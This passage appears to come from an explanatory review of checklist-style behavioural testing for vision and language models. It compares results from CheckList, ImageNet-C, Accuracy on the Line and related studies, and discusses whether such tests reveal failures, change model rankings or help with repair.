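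Sorokin and Friedl found over 90% consistency when they repeated identical inputs, and took no precautions against inconsistent answers during the search. Some of the failures they found may therefore disappear on a second run, especially as the search algorithm favours scenes with low scores. For the comparison with the real car, they ran each image three times and took the majority answer.

### Pictures that contradict what is usually true

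Some of the largest drops in accuracy in recent tests come from images edited to break a familiar rule. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models with yes/no questions about original and altered pictures of seven kinds of subject. One question, about a puma edited to have five legs, was "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Across all seven kinds, the models were right about every original but only 25% of the altered pictures.

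Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, ran a similar test with missing parts, logos, everyday objects and brain scans. They sorted each answer into one of three groups: correct, biased (matching what is usually true) or other. A language model sorted the free-form answers using written criteria, without seeing the image.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on original images | 78.3% | 70.7% |
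| Correct on altered images | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| Biased answers on altered images | 51.3% | 51.0% |
| Other answers on altered images | 2.0% | 2.3% |

Nearly all the errors on altered images follow the usual rule, so poor editing alone doesn't explain them. But the prompts stated that rule before the question, which makes this a stress test and probably raises the number of biased answers. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Adding an enlarged view of the altered region raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, and a crop raised GPT-5's by 4.5, but a user wouldn't normally know which region to enlarge.

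The models may be able to see the change in an edited image and still give the usual answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* by putting solved examples in the prompt. A model that says a three-legged peacock has two legs might first be shown a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "5". With 16 examples, the largest version of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, gained 27.2 points on edited images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. A smaller version gained 15.1 points on edited images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The models could therefore see what had changed in many of the images they originally got wrong.

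But the examples may do more than direct the model's attention to the image. Where possible, half of them showed edited pictures, from which the model could also learn that odd animals are common in this test. The largest model's accuracy at counting legs in ordinary pictures fell by 6.3 points, which would be expected if the examples had made it too likely to report extra legs. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the drop to weak counting ability. Testing the model with sixteen examples of only ordinary animals would help to separate the two explanations.

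In a checklist, the prompt is therefore a test setting, like the share of altered patches. Reminding the model of the usual rule may raise the failure rate, and giving it examples of exceptions can lower the rate by tens of percentage points. A tester should use the same prompt wording as the product will and report it with the result.

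## Do checklists reveal weaknesses that standard benchmarks miss?

Supporters claim that checklists find failures which benchmark scores don't show, rank models differently, and help developers fix models. Each claim could be true without the others. For instance, a test that exposes the same fault in every model is useful but leaves the ranking unchanged. There is good evidence that checklists find hidden failures in language models, and some that they do so in vision models. The evidence on ranking is mixed, and very little of the evidence on repair comes from checklists.

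### Failures behind a good benchmark score

In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList on commercial sentiment models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. All five are long out of date, but the comparison with benchmarks is still useful. The table shows their failure rates on three tests of negation.

| Example and expected answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
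|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor": positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't": positive or neutral | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great": negative | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

BERT and RoBERTa scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard benchmark of film reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues also checked the 18% of its validation sentences that contain a negation, and the two models still got 91.5% and 93.9% right, so checking negation separately on the benchmark would not have revealed the problem. A real review with "not" in it usually has other words that show the writer's opinion, and the template sentences lack them. The change of subject from films to airlines doesn't explain the models' failures on the template sentences, because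 both models were right about almost all short airline sentences with a clearly positive or negative adjective.

A model can fail 74% of tests like the one about the pilot and still be 93% accurate on reviews, because people rarely write such sentences. A model can also fail a test for a reason other than the one the test's name suggests. BERT failed 98.4% of tests in which a negated neutral sentence should stay neutral, but it also failed 94.6% of tests on neutral sentences without negation, because its training data had only positive and negative labels.

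On another task, detecting duplicate questions, BERT and RoBERTa score above human accuracy on benchmarks. But RoBERTa classified "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?" as different questions, and "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as duplicates. It failed every test built from either template, though these failures amount to two faults, however many sentences the templates produce.

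### Do people find more faults with a checklist?

Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team behind Microsoft's sentiment model to a session of about five hours. The team already had its own benchmarks, including one for negation, and years of customer complaints to learn from. It thought of about 30 tests and ran about 20, covering features such as hashtags ("#IHateYou") and implied negation ("I wish it was good"). The team found many faults it had not known about, some of them in areas its benchmarks already covered. There was no comparison group, and Ribeiro and colleagues helped write the tests, so we can't tell how much of this success was due to the method rather than to five hours of expert attention.

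In a user study, 18 participants had two hours to test how well BERT identified duplicate questions, with access to the benchmark's validation data. Six had no guidance, six had a list of capabilities to consider, and six had both the list and the template tools.

| Average per person | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
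| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants found almost three times as many faults with the full set of tools as they did without guidance. They judged for themselves which faults were worth fixing, but a new person who re-rated the faults reached nearly the same totals.

Most of the gain came from the list, which accounts for 3.3 of the 4.0 additional faults. The templates multiplied the cases per test by 40 but added only 0.7 faults, which is well within the variation among six people. In vision, most of the effort has gone into generating images, but if the result carries over, a tester would gain more from a good list of things to check than from many more generated images, such as rotated photographs.

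### ImageNet-C is also a set of generated tests

Checklists and benchmarks are less distinct in vision, because one standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, consists of generated test cases. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, frost and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. Each of the resulting 3.75 million test cases keeps the label of its source photograph, as in Vision Checklist.

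Some corruptions are harder than others, so the summary compares each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E_s,c is a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE_c = Σₛ E_s,c / Σₛ E_s,c(AlexNet),

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of CE_c over the 15 corruptions. Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 30, 35, 40, 50 and 60%, and AlexNet's are 60, 65, 70, 80 and 85%. The sums are 215 and 360, so the corruption error for fog is 60%.

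A second version subtracts each model's error on clean images, to measure how much corruption increases the error. If the clean error rates are 24% for the model and 43.5% for AlexNet, the relative corruption error for fog is (215 − 120)/(360 − 217.5), or 67%. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, accuracy on clean images rose from 56.5% to 76.1% and mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found hardly any change in the relative measure. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images.

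A checklist adds a stated hypothesis to a benchmark like ImageNet-C. A mean corruption error of 76.7% on ImageNet-C means that a model makes about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. It doesn't show whether the model is good enough for a particular use, or whether people could recognise the images. A checklist also lets the tester choose which capabilities to test. All 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C affect picture quality, so the benchmark can't reveal that a model depends on backgrounds or misses objects seen from behind.

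Keeping the results separate also helps, although this is only a matter of reporting. The convolutional network VGG-19, with batch normalisation, has a lower mean corruption error (mCE) than ResNet-18 (81.6% against 84.7%), but ResNet-18 does better on pixelated images, frosted-glass blur and elastic distortion. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the figure for every corruption, so the benchmark already provides this detail.

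### What stricter requirements caught

Hu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison between a checklist for vision and a benchmark. They tested how well 13 classifiers recognised cars against their requirement that a change which doesn't affect people shouldn't affect the model. They then compared the resulting rankings with those from ImageNet-C and its smaller counterpart, CIFAR-10-C.

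None of the models met the requirements, but the failures on ImageNet are less serious than they sound. ResNet-50 was right on 99.53% of clean ImageNet photographs and 99.08% of noisy ones. Hu and colleagues add a safety margin of 1.645 standard deviations, which is one percentage point here, so ResNet-50 would have needed to be right on about 100.5% of the noisy photographs to pass. The standard deviation seems to describe single batches of 50 images. A margin based on the uncertainty of the average over all 200 batches would be about 14 times smaller. ResNet-50 would still have narrowly failed with that margin, but a few other models that slightly exceeded a target might have passed. The failures on CIFAR-10 are more serious. A network called RLAT, for example, fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

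The most convincing weakness that the benchmark missed concerns JPEG compression. The table shows five of the seven CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy over the range people tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| RLAT | 99.1% | 94.4% |
| RLATAugMixNoJSD | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| Gauss50percent | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Augmix_ResNeXt | 98.9% | 95.2% |
| Standard | 97.3% | 93.6% |

RLAT ranks first on CIFAR-10-C but well down the list when tested on a wider range of compression. The benchmark's five compression strengths cover only part of the range that people can cope with. The best models score almost the same at those strengths, but their scores differ more over the wider range.

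Two other weaknesses that Hu and colleagues report are doubtful. They call the network resnext101_a+d inconsistent under noise, though it kept 99.7% of its original labels, more than any other network tested. It ranked fifth of six only because its own target was higher. They also rank RLAT first at keeping its labels under JPEG compression, with 97.7% kept, and RLATAugMixNoJSD last. But RLAT's accuracy fell from 99.3 to 94.4%, so it must have changed at least 4.8% of its answers and can't have kept more than about 95% of its labels on the same images. The two networks' figures may have been swapped, which would also fit Hu and colleagues' statement that RLAT ranks at the bottom for JPEG.

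Overall, the rankings from benchmark accuracy and from Hu and colleagues' accuracy requirement mostly agree. The published ranks give rank correlations from 0.54 to 1 across the eight combinations of dataset and operator, with a median of 0.87. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

### Accuracy on the line

The strongest reason to doubt that new tests will rank models differently comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained over 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and compared each model's accuracy on ordinary test images with its accuracy on images of a different kind. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a line,

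Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted images) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. Take a = 1 and b = −0.4. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy should then get 81% on the shifted images, and one with 95% should get 89%. Both lose accuracy, but the better model stays ahead. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line explains.

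| Ordinary test images | Shifted images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new photographs | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under changed conditions. Where this holds, a developer can pick the model that will do best in fog by choosing the one with the highest ordinary accuracy, but would still need fog images to measure how far accuracy falls.

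The linear trend fails in some cases that matter for testing. Camelyon17, the collection of lymph-node images that Du and colleagues used in Vision Checklist, includes images from a hospital that contributed no training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, the level expected from guessing, to 95% at the new one. The trend also failed for Gaussian noise, but the fit improved to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pixel correlations as natural images. For every corruption, the linear fit was better on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, so for ImageNet classifiers the case against separate corruption tests is stronger than the bottom row suggests.

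A high R² doesn't guarantee that the best models rank in the same order. The comparison includes both very weak and strong models, and a line can fit that whole range closely even if two models half a point apart switch ranks. This matters to buyers, who usually have to choose between models with similar scores.

Miller and colleagues also offer a theory that indicates where to expect exceptions. They consider two classes of points, scattered evenly around opposite centres, and a shift that moves the centres in a random direction. They prove that this shift multiplies every linear classifier's transformed accuracy by nearly the same factor, with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction any given classifier relies on, so the shift favours no classifier.

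The proof holds only if the direction does not depend on the models. If someone chooses it after examining them, the relation can fail completely. Programs such as HyNeA choose the change this way, altering an image until a particular model fails. The relation is therefore a good reason not to expect new rankings from fixed operators such as fog, but gives little reason to rule them out for guided searches.

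### What a predictable average can hide

A model can be better than another on average but do much worse on part of the data, as EffNetV2 does on objects that can be identified only by reading text.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that average scores on widely used benchmarks can hide failures. Their method, OODSelect, takes test images that differ from the training data and looks for groups on which models that score higher on familiar data do worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives examples from chest X-rays. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural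 conditions or an enlarged area around the heart.

OODSelect searches for reversals, so finding some is less surprising than it sounds. Any large set of images will include a few that good models get wrong by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the groups are large and the images in them share recognisable content. Salaudeen and colleagues also separated out images that are just hard to classify.

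Sometimes the overall relation is even reversed, and models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases in which the models that did best on shifted data were less accurate than some others on ordinary data. The paper points out that researchers who keep only the models with the best ordinary accuracy will miss this pattern, which may partly explain why reports of it are rare. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies one cause. When the training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features, a model can use those features to fit the noise, which leads to errors once the data change.

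Shortcuts also undermine methods that predict a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that such methods failed on datasets whose groups combine a class with a misleading attribute, but worked fairly well on groups without a strong shortcut, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. A developer who suspects a shortcut therefore has to test for it directly, using labelled images in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

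### Recent models, side by side

Miller and colleagues limit their main conjecture to models trained only on the ordinary data, and few of today's leading models are trained that way. *DINOv3* (2025) compares image encoders trained on much larger collections. Each encoder is given a simple classifier trained on ImageNet. These scores date from August 2025, and lower is better for ImageNet-C.

| Model | ImageNet | New photographs (V2) | Hard photographs (A) | Renditions (R) | Corruptions (C) |
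|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 89.0% | 92.2% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 84.6% | 92.2% | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 19.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 79.3% | 81.6% | 85.2% | 33.0 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9% | 79.5% | 74.5% | 82.3% | 29.5 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 81.7% | 81.1% | 24.1 |

The six models rank in almost the same order on Recht and colleagues' new photographs as on ImageNet, but in a very different order on corrupted images, where DINOv2 rises from last to third and SigLIP 2 falls from second to fifth. EVA-CLIP and AIMv2 are level on ImageNet, but EVA-CLIP scores 7 points higher on hard photographs and AIMv2 does better on corrupted images. A buyer would learn more from these columns than from the first one, though all of them come from existing benchmarks rather than checklists.

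Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?*, measured 326 models on nine qualities, including robustness, reliance on the object instead of the background, and how evenly accuracy is spread across classes. Most of these improved together with accuracy. The main exception was calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right), which had little connection with most of the other qualities.

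Models trained on images with text are a different kind of exception. In a comparison of 24 such models with their ordinary counterparts, the image-text models averaged 74% accuracy on ImageNet and the ordinary models 81%. But the image-text models kept nearly all of their accuracy on drawings, silhouettes and other unusual styles, while the ordinary models kept only 56% of theirs. Someone who needs to classify drawings would therefore choose the wrong group if they ranked the models by ImageNet accuracy alone.

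The most extreme result needs checking before anyone relies on it. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 networks trained in the usual way with the same designs trained by a newer recipe. Accuracy was 79% with the usual training and 80% with the newer recipe, but the share of accuracy kept on ImageNet-C fell from 50% to 6%. That would leave the newer versions right on only about 5% of corrupted images. ImageNet-C includes slight changes in brightness and contrast that barely reduce most networks' accuracy, so a fault in the evaluation may explain the fall. Hesse and colleagues attribute it to overfitting.

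*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) also finds large differences between models with similar benchmark scores. ResNet-152 classified 99.1% of the original images correctly and a large ConvNeXt 99.6%, but on versions that kept only shape cues, ResNet-152 scored 35% and the ConvNeXt 84%. Part of the contrast comes from the original test being so easy that both models scored close to 100%. A harder benchmark might have separated them without isolating shape.

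None of these studies tests whether a checklist predicts failures in use better than a benchmark does. To find out, researchers could rank a set of models by checklist results, by ImageNet accuracy and by ImageNet-C, then see which ranking best matches the number of errors each model makes over several months of real use. Hu and colleagues compare rankings but have no record of errors in real use to check them against. Du and colleagues find weaknesses in two models but do not check how many of these a tester would have found with existing benchmarks.

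### Do the results help developers fix models?

The Microsoft team planned to use its next version to fix the faults it had found, but Ribeiro and colleagues report no measurements of the result. In vision, the best evidence comes from AdaVision, where training on images from topics the model failed on removed nearly twice as many errors as training on ordinary images, without lowering ImageNet accuracy. However, AdaVision is a guided search, so this doesn't show that a fixed checklist would find equally useful training images.

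Repairing one weakness can also make a model less accurate elsewhere. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two vision-language models on images with misleading cues. The more kinds of misleading cue the training set contained, the better the models handled kinds they had not seen. But their accuracy on ordinary images fell, possibly because they had learned a new shortcut, such as always rejecting the obvious answer.

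Small groups of test images make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several repair methods and found that the repaired models did much better on the validation images used to choose between them than on the final test images. Some groups had only two images, so a model could get both right by luck. A model that guesses correctly half the time would get both right one time in four. If a developer tried 20 independent settings, at least one would almost certainly get both right and look like a successful repair.

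To solve this, the developer needs more photographs of the rare group, not more variants of those two images. The developer should set some of the new photographs aside until the repair is finished.

Training on the checklist's own operators is also risky because a model trained on rotated patches, for example, may pass the rotation test without getting better at anything else. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not help with other types, and they ask researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's corruptions. To check for this problem, the developer could repair the model using one set of operators and then test it with operators not used in training.
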